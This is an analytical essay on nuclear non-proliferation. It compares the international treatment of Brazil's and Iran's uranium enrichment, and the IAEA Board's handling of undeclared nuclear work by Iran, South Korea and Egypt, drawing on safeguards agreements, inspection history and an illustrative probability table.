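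ABACC runs a common accounting system in which plant operators in Argentina and Brazil declare their nuclear material, and it sends inspectors from each country to check the other's plants. In December 1991 the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed a four-party safeguards agreement, which has been in force since March 1994, according to the IAEA's *Brazil, Federative Republic of*. The agreement requires the IAEA to do whatever it needs to verify the material, while avoiding unnecessary duplication of ABACC's work and protecting technological secrets. The two inspectorates share procedures and train together. In December 2025, ABACC held a week-long course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA. Part of the course took place at Resende, and the speakers included navy specialists.

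This arrangement reassures Argentina in a way that an IAEA report might not. Argentine inspectors see the plants themselves, and they come from a country with enrichment experience, so they can understand what they see. Argentina also has little reason to overlook problems, since it would suffer first if its inspectors missed something. If the neighbour with the strongest motive to be suspicious is satisfied, a distant government has less reason to worry.

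Two states that inspect each other might agree to overlook each other's lapses. The agreement guards against that by requiring the IAEA to reach its own conclusion about both. A bigger weakness is that ABACC, like the IAEA in Brazil, works mainly from what the two states declare, so it could miss a hidden workshop. Some of Argentina's confidence must also come from politics, because both countries had replaced military governments with elected ones before they set up ABACC.

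### What the panels hid

In February and March 2004, IAEA inspectors visited Resende, which was still under construction, and found panels around the centrifuges. The panels hid the casings and the rotors, which are the tubes that spin inside them. Brazilian officials said the panels protected a design that was 25% more efficient than existing ones and used electromagnetic bearings to hold up the rotor.

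How much this mattered depends on what inspectors have to rule out. They guard against the removal of declared product by weighing and sampling the cylinders of uranium gas that enter and leave. Enriching uranium beyond the declared level would usually require re-routing pipes between the cascades, so inspectors also need to see the pipework. An operator who brings in undeclared uranium and enriches it between visits is harder to detect. A rotor's dimensions are a good guide to what each machine can do, and an inspector who knows that can compare the plant's capacity with its declared output. The rotors would also have given clues about where the design came from. Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, reportedly told a Brazilian newspaper that IAEA officials suspected a link to the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. One Brazilian scientist called the idea absurd.

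Brazil argued that inspectors did not need full visual access to detect diversion, and that it had screened centrifuges from the IAEA's view before without trouble. Critics answered that those centrifuges were in a small pilot plant, whereas an industrial plant handles enough uranium for some to go missing unnoticed.

After inspectors made a three-day visit, the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle with Brazil on 25 November. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) describes it as acceptance of Brazil's proposal. The terms are confidential, but Morrison's sources indicate that Brazil made the panels smaller and let inspectors see pipes and valves, while the IAEA dropped its demand for unrestricted access. Brazil also accepted closer monitoring at the points where gas enters and leaves the cascades.

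On technical grounds, this was a reasonable bargain. If inspectors can account for everything that enters and leaves a cascade hall, they have much less need to know how the machines inside work. The method fails only if there is an entry or exit they don't know about, so seeing the pipes mattered more to them than seeing the rotors.

The dispute attracted so much attention because the IAEA was investigating Iran's enrichment at the same time. Milhollin and Palmer argued in *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and for any other treaty member that built an enrichment plant. Brazilians resented the comparison with Iran. Brazil had been open about its plans to enrich since the early 1990s, and the IAEA had not found it in breach of its obligations. This record answers the suggestion that Brazil was behaving like Iran, but the worry about precedent would hold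 even if everyone were certain of Brazil's good intentions.

American officials also used the argument from precedent against South Korea for decades, but they applied it much less firmly to Brazil. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse enrichment equipment to any country without a full-scale working plant, and Brazil's plant at Resende had not yet opened. That October the Carnegie Endowment (2004) published a complaint that the gap between Bush's goals and his policy was more striking in Brazil than anywhere else. The same month Secretary of State Colin Powell visited Brazil and said it did not belong in the same category as Iran or North Korea.

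Washington treated South Korea and Brazil differently for a practical reason. It could keep South Korea from getting a plant by pressuring Seoul and its suppliers. Brazil's navy had been making centrifuges for two decades, so a ban on sales would have come too late to prevent the capability. In this sense, Brazil's past secrecy had helped it, though it might have counted against it. Stopping Resende would have required sanctions or threats against a democracy that few officials thought wanted a bomb.

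The plant was hard to justify on economic grounds. Morrison put its cost at $180 million and the expected saving at $10–12 million a year, so it would take at least 15 years to pay for itself even if it cost nothing to run. But a poor investment is weak evidence of a weapons plan when there is another obvious motive. Brazil had repeatedly struggled to get nuclear technology from abroad, and Kassenova's interviewees described a country that wanted to be self-sufficient and to have more standing in the world.

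### Refusing the Additional Protocol

The same outlook explains much of Brazil's refusal to sign the Additional Protocol. Kassenova says the main reason is reluctance to accept new obligations while the nuclear-armed states make so little progress towards disarmament. Before becoming president in 2003, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked what good it would do to disarm and "keep a slingshot while he comes at me with a cannon". Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had advanced their own disarmament. Officials also want to protect the centrifuge design and the navy's freedom to work.

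The worry about secrets is the weaker argument, because the protocol allows a state to cover sensitive equipment during a visit, much as Brazil already does at Resende. The complaint about fairness is stronger, since the nuclear-armed states did promise to pursue disarmament, but it doesn't help an inspector determine whether Brazil has an undeclared site.

Other governments have partly accepted the arrangement. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, made the Additional Protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group exempted states in a regional accounting system approved by the IAEA's board, which in practice meant Brazil and Argentina.

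Brazil's refusal of the Additional Protocol is only weak evidence of weapons intent. A state with something to hide would refuse it, but so would a peaceful state that had argued for decades that the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unfair. Refusing to open a particular building that inspectors had grounds to ask about would be far more worrying. The drawback of Brazil's position is that inspectors cannot gather the evidence that would justify lowering observers' prior estimate of the risk, so observers have to rely more on that estimate.

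### Fuel that leaves ordinary inspection

The Brazilian navy's nuclear-powered submarine will make inspection harder. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans nuclear weapons but not other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine propulsion. As with South Korea's planned submarines, ordinary inspection would not work at sea, and a navy will not want to disclose its reactor's design.

Article 13 of the four-party agreement replaces the usual checks with "special procedures", but only while nuclear material is being used for propulsion. Ordinary inspection resumes once the material returns to other uses. A state that wants to use the procedures must tell the IAEA what it plans and confirm that the material will not go into a nuclear explosive. It must then agree an arrangement with the IAEA that specifies, as far as possible, when the procedures begin and end, and keep the agency informed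 of the total quantity and composition of the fuel. The arrangement cannot require the state to reveal classified details of the reactor.

A government could declare uranium to be submarine fuel and then divert it to weapons during the years when inspectors cannot check it. Brazil plans to use low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment before it could go into a weapon, though not much if the fuel is near the 20% limit. Inspectors could reduce the risk by measuring the fuel before the navy loads it, sealing the reactor, and measuring the fuel again when it comes out. The negotiations will determine how much of this Brazil accepts.

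Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks on such an arrangement, according to the IAEA (2024). No state has yet used this kind of provision for a submarine, and Brazil and Australia are the first to negotiate seriously over one. After Trump's October 2025 announcement about South Korean submarines, InDepthNews reported that both sets of talks were confidential and still under way, and warned that Japan and South Korea might follow.

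Governments on the IAEA's board have been courteous about Brazil's plans. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna defended every member's right to hold confidential talks. Australia needs a similar deal. In *IAEA11月理事会(議題5(e) 海軍原子力推進(ブラジル))ステートメント*, Japan's representative, 清水, acknowledged that the technical discussions had accelerated and that inspectors regularly check design information. Japan also encouraged all states to adopt the Additional Protocol.

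*Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the navy now expects the submarine in 2038, 13 years late, and says it needs another $194 million a year. The delay leaves time to settle the terms. A government secretly using the project to get a bomb would probably have found the money sooner.

### Would tolerance survive a quarrel?

Relations between Washington and Brasília deteriorated badly in 2026. The United States imposed tariffs on Brazilian goods and designated Brazil's two largest criminal gangs as terrorist organisations, which led Brazilian officials to fear military intervention. Brazil has withheld approval of Trump's nominee for ambassador, Daniel Perez, and Washington responded in August by revoking the Brazilian ambassador's multiple-entry visa.

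On 19 August, while campaigning for re-election, Lula visited Aramar and said that the submarine would help Brazil enrich uranium for peaceful purposes and "sell to the world". Lusa's *Brazil* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Brazil must be prepared, so that its adversaries know it has the strength to say no. He was speaking about a submarine during an election in which sovereignty was a main theme, and he cited the constitutional limit to peaceful use, though a suspicious listener could hear a hint of deterrence in his words. *Lula defende enriquecimento de urânio para fins pacíficos no Brasil* (Freitas, 2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, drew the parallel with Iran, noting that Lula had long defended Iranian enrichment too.

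Brazil's dealings with Russia also look less alarming in detail than in headlines. Rosatom's new joint venture with a private Brazilian company, Nadina Minerals, will explore for and extract critical minerals, according to World Nuclear News' *Brazil's NBEPar and Rosatom create joint venture*. It does not involve enrichment. The Kremlin adviser Nikolai Patrushev made only an offer of wider nuclear cooperation to the government in Brasília on 4 August, as Schanner (2026) reported in *'Soberania nuclear não é fazer tudo sozinho'* for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

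Brazil declined an American invitation to a seminar on small reactors in Buenos Aires in June, and its foreign ministry blamed short notice (Della Coletta's 2026 *Brasil evita seminário sobre energia nuclear apesar de convite do governo Trump*). But in September the two countries' nuclear regulators signed a memorandum on exchanging unclassified information, including on safeguards. The memorandum excludes information about proliferation-sensitive technology, and Brazil signed a separate memorandum with Russia's regulator the same week (Petronotícias' *ANSN ASSINA ACORDOS COM EUA E RÚSSIA PARA AMPLIAR COOPERAÇÃO*).

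In these months, no American official has publicly described Brazil's enrichment as a sign of weapons intent. After Lula won re-election in October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the problems to resolve were the lack of an ambassador, trade and unspecified "other matters" (Lucas (2026), in *Rubio fala sobre relação com governo Lula e cobra autorização para embaixador*). Rubio and Brazil's foreign minister reportedly plan to meet before the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Morales (2026), in *Brazil and US Eye Talks Before Miami Summit*).

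Officials' silence on the subject is modest evidence, because they may have had more urgent things to argue about. But this administration had gone to war with Iran, where enrichment was a central issue, and was already using tariffs, visas and terrorist designations against Brazil. Officials could easily have added an accusation about a partly screened enrichment plant if they had believed it, or thought others would. The tolerance has so far continued even as relations have worsened, which suggests that it depends more on a belief that Brazil has little interest in a bomb than on friendship. On Wendt's account, Americans would view the plant more harshly only if they came to see Brazil as an enemy, and a dispute over tariffs and an ambassador has not gone that far.

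## Why was Iran's enrichment taken as a sign of weapons intent?

Iran, like Brazil, built centrifuges in secret and said it wanted them for peaceful purposes. Brazil's plant still runs, but Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants in June 2025. Iranian officials attribute the difference to hostility toward Iran, while American and Israeli officials cite what Iran built and what it hid. An observer can test both explanations by examining Iran's capacity and conduct before considering that it is an enemy of the governments judging it.

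### Plants without a reactor to feed

In the early 2000s Iran was building an underground enrichment plant at Natanz with room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran had no working power reactor. Russia was building one at Bushehr and had agreed to supply the fuel, so Natanz had no obvious customer. The plant was also an odd size for making reactor fuel. Iran's first centrifuges each did at most about one unit of separative work a year. At that rate, a full plant would have met less than half the needs of one large reactor, but it could have enriched enough uranium for about nine weapons a year.

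Ambitious planning could explain this mismatch, since Iran said it wanted about twenty reactors, and a country with such plans might well build the fuel plant first. In 2014 the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said Iran would eventually need 190,000 units a year, nearly enough for two large reactors. Brazil's plant is also too small for its reactors, but Brazil had a reactor that could use the fuel from the start. Iran would have needed Russian help to make the type of fuel Bushehr burns.

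Iran's second plant, Fordow, is harder to explain as a source of fuel. Iran dug it into a mountain near Qom and designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges. With its first-generation machines, Fordow would have taken at least 35 years to enrich one year's fuel for a large reactor. Starting with uranium already enriched to 5%, it could have produced enough material for up to two weapons a year. Iran said it wanted a back-up in case somebody bombed Natanz. That fear was reasonable, but Fordow was too small to secure a fuel supply and could only have preserved Iran's ability to enrich uranium.

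Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% is the evidence about capacity that is hardest to reconcile with a purely civilian programme. Iran began enriching to that level in April 2021, although none of its reactors runs on uranium of that purity. It said it would use the material to make medical isotopes, but by March 2022 it had turned only about 2 kg into targets for that purpose, and the stock later passed 400 kg. Iran also experimented with how it connected its newer centrifuges, and in January 2023 it produced a very small amount of uranium enriched to 84%.

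### How well Iran's reasons fit

Iran has good reason to distrust foreign suppliers. Before the 1979 revolution, the Shah's government bought a share in Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, and hired a West German firm to build the Bushehr nuclear plant. After the revolution, Iran received no enriched uranium from Eurodif, and the German firm left the plant unfinished. In 2009 Iran sought new fuel for its research reactor in Tehran, but talks failed, and it began enriching uranium to 20% itself the next year. This history is a good reason to want low-enriched uranium and a fair one to want a little at 20%, but it doesn't justify producing material that none of Iran's reactors can use.

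Iran also appeals to its treaty rights. In June 2025, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna cited the right to peaceful nuclear energy and added that "60% uranium enrichment is not prohibited under the NPT" (*Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The second point is correct, and inspectors were still monitoring the stock at the time. But treaty rights do not explain why Iran alone among states without nuclear weapons chose to enrich uranium to that level.

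Retaliation fits the timing much better. On 11 April 2021, an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and announced two days later that it would enrich uranium to 60%. Iran's parliament had already passed a law expanding the nuclear programme and ending the extra inspections under the Additional Protocol. Iran justified these steps by citing the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal.

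The pace of production afterwards also looks like bargaining. Iran slowed production in mid-2023 under an informal understanding with Washington, sped it up that November and diluted a little of the stock early in 2024. In 2025 Iran International, an opposition-leaning broadcaster, quoted an Iranian warning that the last time foreigners had ignored Tehran, "we increased 60 percent enrichment sevenfold". A government racing to build a bomb would have little reason to dilute its most highly enriched uranium, although Iran diluted too little to lengthen the time it would need to build one.

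Retaliation and bargaining are Iran's most convincing explanations for its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, but both depend on other governments fearing that it could build a bomb. Uranium enriched to 4% would have put little pressure on them. If Iran made the stock for leverage, it was deliberately using its closeness to a bomb as pressure, which is hard to distinguish from hedging.

### What Iran hid

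In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed the Natanz plant and a heavy-water site at Arak. The safeguards rule Iran then followed required it to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret did not clearly break the rules. Inspectors later found that Iran had broken them by importing uranium from China in 1991 without reporting it, and by testing centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran.

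In 2003, Iran accepted a stricter rule that requires a state to notify the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. It disclosed Fordow only in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced that they knew about it. Iran said it had returned to the old rule in 2007, and the IAEA replied that a state cannot do that on its own. According to the IAEA, Iran is now the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the stricter rule. Reuters reported that Iran declared its fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, the same day the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance.

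A peaceful state in Iran's position might also have hidden its enrichment plants, because the United States was pressing suppliers not to deal with Iran and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iran's fear of bombing turned out to be justified. Secret sites alone are therefore moderate evidence of weapons intent.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues Regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear explosive. Fear of attack does not explain such work. The effort did not get beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills. Some activities continued after 2003, but the IAEA had no credible indications of any after 2009. American intelligence also judged that the coordinated effort stopped in 2003. In 2018 Israel published documents,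 including plans for five warheads, that it said its agents had stolen from a warehouse in Tehran. Iran denies that it ever had a weapons programme and calls such documents forgeries.

Physical evidence came in 2019 and 2020, when inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan, and found man-made uranium particles at each, according to the IAEA (2025). A fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, had been extensively cleared. In May 2025 the agency concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had been part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s (Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material*, 2025). It also found that Iran had kept nuclear material or equipment from the programme at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, as the Institute for Science and International Security highlighted.

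Iran explained each place separately. Its mission wrote that Varamin had been a plant for extracting sodium sulphate, that Turquzabad was a district of warehouses for goods such as detergent and tyres, and that the city had cleared Lavisan-Shian for a road. It said scavengers had demolished an abandoned building at Marivan for the iron. It attributed the particles to sabotage and said it had shown the IAEA traces of the sabotage on 28 May 2025. It also complained that the agency was reopening matters its board had closed in 2015 and relying on forged material from Israel.

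The complaint about sources deserves some weight. Israel had publicly named Turquzabad before inspectors went there, and it has killed Iranian nuclear scientists, so it had a motive to plant evidence and perhaps the means. But the inspectors collected the particles themselves, after 2015. Saboteurs would have had to contaminate three sites, and sabotage would not explain the clearance of the fourth. Iran's account is much less likely than the IAEA's because it depends on several unrelated innocent explanations for sites that the agency links to one programme.

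All this evidence is old, however. A government that abandoned weapons research in 2003 might have hidden the remains to avoid punishment. But destroying them would have been safer, so storing them for another fifteen years is harder to explain unless officials thought the remains might one day be useful.

### How the threshold stopped protecting Iran

Until late 2023, Iranian officials usually played down any interest in nuclear weapons, citing a religious decree by Khamenei that forbids them. Their language changed after Hamas, a Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel that October and set off a regional war. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Texas National Security Review, 2026), Brewer, a former American intelligence officer, traced the change using public statements, press reports and conversations with officials. Brewer found that Iran's leaders at first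 treated their nearness to a bomb as an asset and later as a danger.

In January 2024 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on television that the country had achieved deterrence without breaking any rules. A month later his predecessor, Ali Akbar Salehi, compared a bomb to a car and implied that Iran had already made the engine and the gearbox. In April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel in reply to an attack on its consulate in Syria. Before Israel responded, the general in charge of protecting Iran's nuclear sites warned that Israeli threats to them could lead Iran to rethink its nuclear doctrine. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said Iran would have no choice but to change its doctrine if its existence were threatened.

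Brewer thinks the implied threat worked for a while. The United States declined to censure Iran at the IAEA in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because officials feared that Iran would expand its programme in response. American forces were also slow to answer attacks by Iranian-backed armed groups, which had carried out more than 170 by early February 2024. Washington was also trying to stop the war in Gaza from spreading. The nuclear programme made its caution easier to justify, but it is hard to say how much of that caution the programme caused.

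In the summer and autumn of 2024, Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, the Lebanese group Iran had relied on to retaliate if it was attacked, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's missiles and rockets. In October, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iran's best air defences. These losses gave Iranian officials more reason to threaten to build a bomb, but they did so less often. Brewer infers that they had come to believe such threats would invite an attack.

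Meanwhile, Iranian scientists were quietly doing work that would shorten the path to a weapon, including computer modelling, metallurgy and research on conventional explosives. American officials did not think this meant Iran had decided to build one. But by July 2024 US intelligence had dropped its standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Late that year or early in 2025, Iran reportedly began to explore a cruder weapon design that it could build sooner.

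The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann has argued that a state without a bomb can deter attack if it can make fissile material, has a great deal at stake and has no programme unambiguously meant for weapons. Iran arguably met all these conditions, and Israel attacked anyway. Comparing the expected harm from an Iranian bomb with the risks of attacking helps explain why. Iran's threats and research raised the estimated probability of a bomb, while the loss of Hezbollah and of Iran's air defences made an attack less risky. Both changes favoured bombing, even if Khamenei's intentions had stayed the same.

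American policy also influenced Israel's decisions. Israel considered striking nuclear sites in October 2024, but Brewer thinks it held back mainly because the Biden administration urged it to. The Trump administration approved a strike in 2025. Iran is only one case, and the evidence about what its leaders believed is indirect, so the case does not prove that a threshold capability always fails to deter.

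### Two wars and a missing stockpile

Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Iran were still holding indirect talks in Geneva on 26 February 2026. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked again. According to Brewer, their aim this time was to bring down Iran's government and destroy its conventional forces.

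Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and then a memorandum, which the American and Iranian presidents signed on 17 June. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed that, at a minimum, it would dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end its sanctions. The two governments had sixty days, extendable by agreement, to negotiate a final deal that would also settle the future of enrichment. Fighting resumed within two weeks, when the United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships and retaliated.

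No final deal has followed. On 12 November President Trump said the United States did not need one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The secretary of Iran's national security council insists that the enriched uranium will stay in the country (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*). The memorandum's minimum terms would allow this.

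Inspectors still cannot account for Iran's enriched uranium. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting. Satellite images have shown regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The Arms Control Association presumes that the IAEA is worried about Iran moving some of it to the uninspected enrichment plant. The traffic alone is poor evidence of that, because it could also come from repair crews and guards.

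In September, just after the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Later that month, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, says there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out. The safeguards agreement does not allow Iran to make access depend on a deal.

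A refusal after June 2025 is weaker evidence of intent, though, than one before it. A peaceful state that had twice been attacked from the air might also hesitate to disclose where its most valuable material is, because inspectors' reports could help an enemy choose targets. The restrictions Iran imposed from 2021 onwards are better evidence because they came before the bombing. Its refusal to open undamaged sites other than Bushehr also weakens the argument from safety.

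### Iran as an enemy

Iran and the United States have been hostile since the revolution, when Iranian students seized the American embassy and held its staff for more than a year. Iran's leaders reject Israel's right to exist, and they have armed groups that attack Israeli and American forces. These are good reasons to expect an Iranian bomb to do more harm than a Japanese one. Groups such as Hezbollah might also take greater risks if they believed a nuclear-armed Iran would protect them.

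Hostility is also some evidence about whether Iran wants a bomb, because a state with two nuclear-armed enemies has more reason than most to want one. That motive is self-defence rather than unusual aggression, and bombing Iran has probably strengthened it. Khamenei's decree against nuclear weapons may also count for less now that his son Mojtaba has succeeded him.

American policy before 1979 suggests how much the relationship matters. In the 1970s Washington was ready to sell the Shah several reactors, although he had reportedly told a French magazine that Iran would have nuclear weapons sooner than people thought, a remark his government denied. American officials were uneasy about the Shah's ambitions and tried to keep a veto over reprocessing, much as they did with South Korea. They still trusted a friendly Iran with more technology than they would later allow a hostile one. The comparison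 is imperfect because the secret sites and weapons research came after the revolution, so Iran's conduct changed along with its government.

Iran calls its treatment a double standard. Its officials often point out that Israel has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, yet faces no sanctions for them. In the June 2025 paper, Iran's mission accused the Western sponsors of a resolution against Iran of breaking their own commitments under the 2015 deal. It said the IAEA was using intelligence from Israel, which it called a "staunch enemy", and remarked that "Repeating a claim does not make it true".

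The charge that the United States applies a double standard to Israel is a fair criticism of American policy. Israel broke no promise by staying outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that does not explain why the United States tolerates one arsenal in the region and goes to war to prevent another. The double standard has little bearing on the purpose of Iran's uranium, however, except that Israel's weapons give Iran another motive to seek its own. The American withdrawal from the 2015 deal is more relevant, because it makes Iran's later expansion of enrichment look more like retaliation.

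### Judging the programme without the name

Suppose an observer learns what a country has built and done, but not which country it is. The observer considers whether the programme is peaceful, the country is hedging, or it firmly intends to build a bomb. The numbers below are invented, and the pieces of evidence are treated as independent. Each final estimate is the product of the figures in its column, divided by the sum of the three columns' products.

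| | Peaceful | Hedging | Intends to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting estimate** | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| **Chance of a large 60% stock with no civilian use** | 1% | 30% | 50% |
| **Chance of secret sites and past weapons research** | 2% | 30% | 80% |
| **Chance of having built no bomb by June 2025** | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| **Final estimate** | 2% | 87% | 11% |

Even an observer who began with great confidence in the country would end up almost sure that its programme was not purely peaceful. Without the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, the same observer would put the probability of a peaceful programme at about 44%. Iran might have looked roughly like this before 2021, as might Brazil after its president exposed the test shaft in 1990. Brazil then opened its plants to Argentine inspectors and never accumulated such a stock, so the observer could reasonably come to trust Brazil more than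 Iran without knowing either country's name.

The estimate for a firm intention to build depends heavily on how we interpret Iran's restraint. Iran had the material for a bomb for several years and did not make one. The table is based on the assumption that only one determined state in ten would have waited that long. But such a state might have waited because it expected Israeli or American intelligence to detect the work and airstrikes to stop it before the bomb was finished. If half of determined states would have waited, the final estimate for a firm intention to build rises from 11% to about 38%, and the estimate for hedging falls to about 61%.

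Hedging remains the most likely explanation in both versions. It also fits the views of American and Israeli intelligence, which, according to Brewer, both judged before their countries' strikes in June 2025 that Khamenei had not approved building a bomb. An observer who ignored Iran's identity would have had good reason to demand stricter inspection of Iran than of Japan or Brazil. To justify an attack, the observer would also have needed to know how much harm an Iranian bomb would do and to whom. Estimating that requires knowing who Iran's enemies are.

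## Does the International Atomic Energy Agency judge like cases alike?

The IAEA comes closer than any government to assessing countries without regard to who they are. Its staff, the secretariat, take measurements and report what they find. But the Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments with their own allies and rivals, decides whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement. Between 2003 and 2005, the secretariat told the Board about undeclared nuclear work in Iran, South Korea and Egypt. The Board found Iran in non-compliance, but made no such finding about South Korea, an American ally, or Egypt, an American partner.

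### What South Korea and Egypt had not declared

In August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol came into force, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at its atomic energy research institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. They vaporised uranium metal, used lasers tuned to strip electrons from uranium-235 atoms but not from uranium-238, and pulled the uranium-235 aside with an electric field. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), they produced about 200 mg of enriched uranium from 3.5 kg of natural uranium. The product averaged 10.2% uranium-235 and reached 77% in places, above the 60% of Iran's stock. But it contained only about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

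Inspectors then learned that South Korean laboratories had made about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s without reporting it, and that some of it had gone into the laser experiments. They also learned that in 1981 scientists had irradiated 2.5 kg of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul, then dissolved it the next spring to study how to separate the plutonium. The irradiated uranium contained about 0.7 g of plutonium, which was of very high weapons quality but amounted to less than 1/11,000 of a significant quantity. South Korea said its government had neither known of these experiments nor authorised them.

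South Korea had not been open about its experiments either. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the Seoul reactor site. It raised the matter in December 1999, but South Korea acknowledged the plutonium experiment only in March 2004, after further samples confirmed the result. South Korea had also reported the irradiated fuel to the IAEA as unirradiated waste. It twice refused visits to its laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003, which was probably within its rights because the Additional Protocol was not yet in force. But it also falsely insisted that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

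The Egyptian case began when IAEA staff noticed that published scientific papers described undeclared work. Egypt had failed to report 67 kg of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kg of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10%. Between 1990 and 2003 its scientists had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Dissolving irradiated uranium is an early step in reprocessing, though Egypt had no reprocessing or enrichment plant. Egypt attributed the lapses to "differing interpretations" of its obligations, according to the Arms Control Association.

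| | Iran | South Korea | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most sensitive work** | Centrifuge and laser enrichment; small plutonium separation | Laser enrichment; small plutonium separation | Irradiating and dissolving uranium and thorium |
| **Undeclared uranium** | About 830 kg used in experiments, plus 1.6 kg of gas for centrifuge tests | About 154 kg of metal; 200 mg enriched | About 70 kg, plus fuel rods |
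| **Period** | About 18 years, to 2003 | Separate experiments, 1979–2000 | 1990–2003 for the main experiments |
| **Scale intended** | Industrial | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| **Response to inspectors** | Changing accounts; suspended enrichment work, then resumed part of it | Denials and refusals, then active cooperation from August 2004 | Admitted inspectors within three weeks; corrected its records |
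| **Military purpose** | Plausible | No sign | No sign |
| **Board's decision** | Non-compliance, September 2005; reported to the Security Council, February 2006 | "Serious concern", November 2004; no finding | Concern, early 2005; no finding |

The uranium totals do not explain the Board's decisions well. Iran's 830 kg was mostly unenriched and far too little for a bomb. The scale Iran intended was much more alarming, because the experiments supported the plant it was building at Natanz.

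### Why the Board made no finding about South Korea

The IAEA's Board called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a matter of "serious concern" (IAEA, 2004). It added that the quantities involved were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating actively. The Board did not adopt a resolution or use the word "non-compliance".

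The word "non-compliance" has legal consequences. Under the IAEA's statute, the Board "shall report" non-compliance to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Safeguards agreements give the Board more choice, and in November 2003 the IAEA's lawyers concluded that the Board had discretion over whether to report a state. Still, a Board that wanted to keep South Korea away from the Security Council had good reason to avoid the word.

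*Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay, 2015) describes a disagreement within the US government about how to handle South Korea's violation. Officials responsible for Korea did not want the Board to treat an ally the same way as Iran. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, suggested that reporting South Korea could show that the country was not seeking weapons. Some suspected that he really wanted a precedent for reporting Iran. South Korea lobbied hard against a report, and the American ambassador eventually told the Board that the violation did not merit one.

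Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, thinks South Korea and Egypt were both clearly in non-compliance. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he calls the Board's decisions "unfortunate precedents" and attributes the South Korean decision partly to politics, since the Board had not yet made a finding about Iran's much more serious violations and South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear programme. He thinks the Board probably took the South Korean precedent into account when it considered Egypt.

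Australia defended the Board's approach by arguing that not every breach amounts to non-compliance. It pointed out that South Korea's experiments were small and brief, and were not part of a continuing programme to produce weapons material. Peter Jenkins, a former British representative on the Board, found that the cases the Board thought needed reporting had all involved deliberate concealment and some reason to suspect that the state wanted the capacity to make weapons. South Korea's record arguably includes deliberate concealment, but inspectors found no sign in the work they were investigating that it wanted this capacity. Even Goldschmidt agrees that neither South Korea nor Egypt showed any sign of military involvement or a systematic effort to evade inspection.

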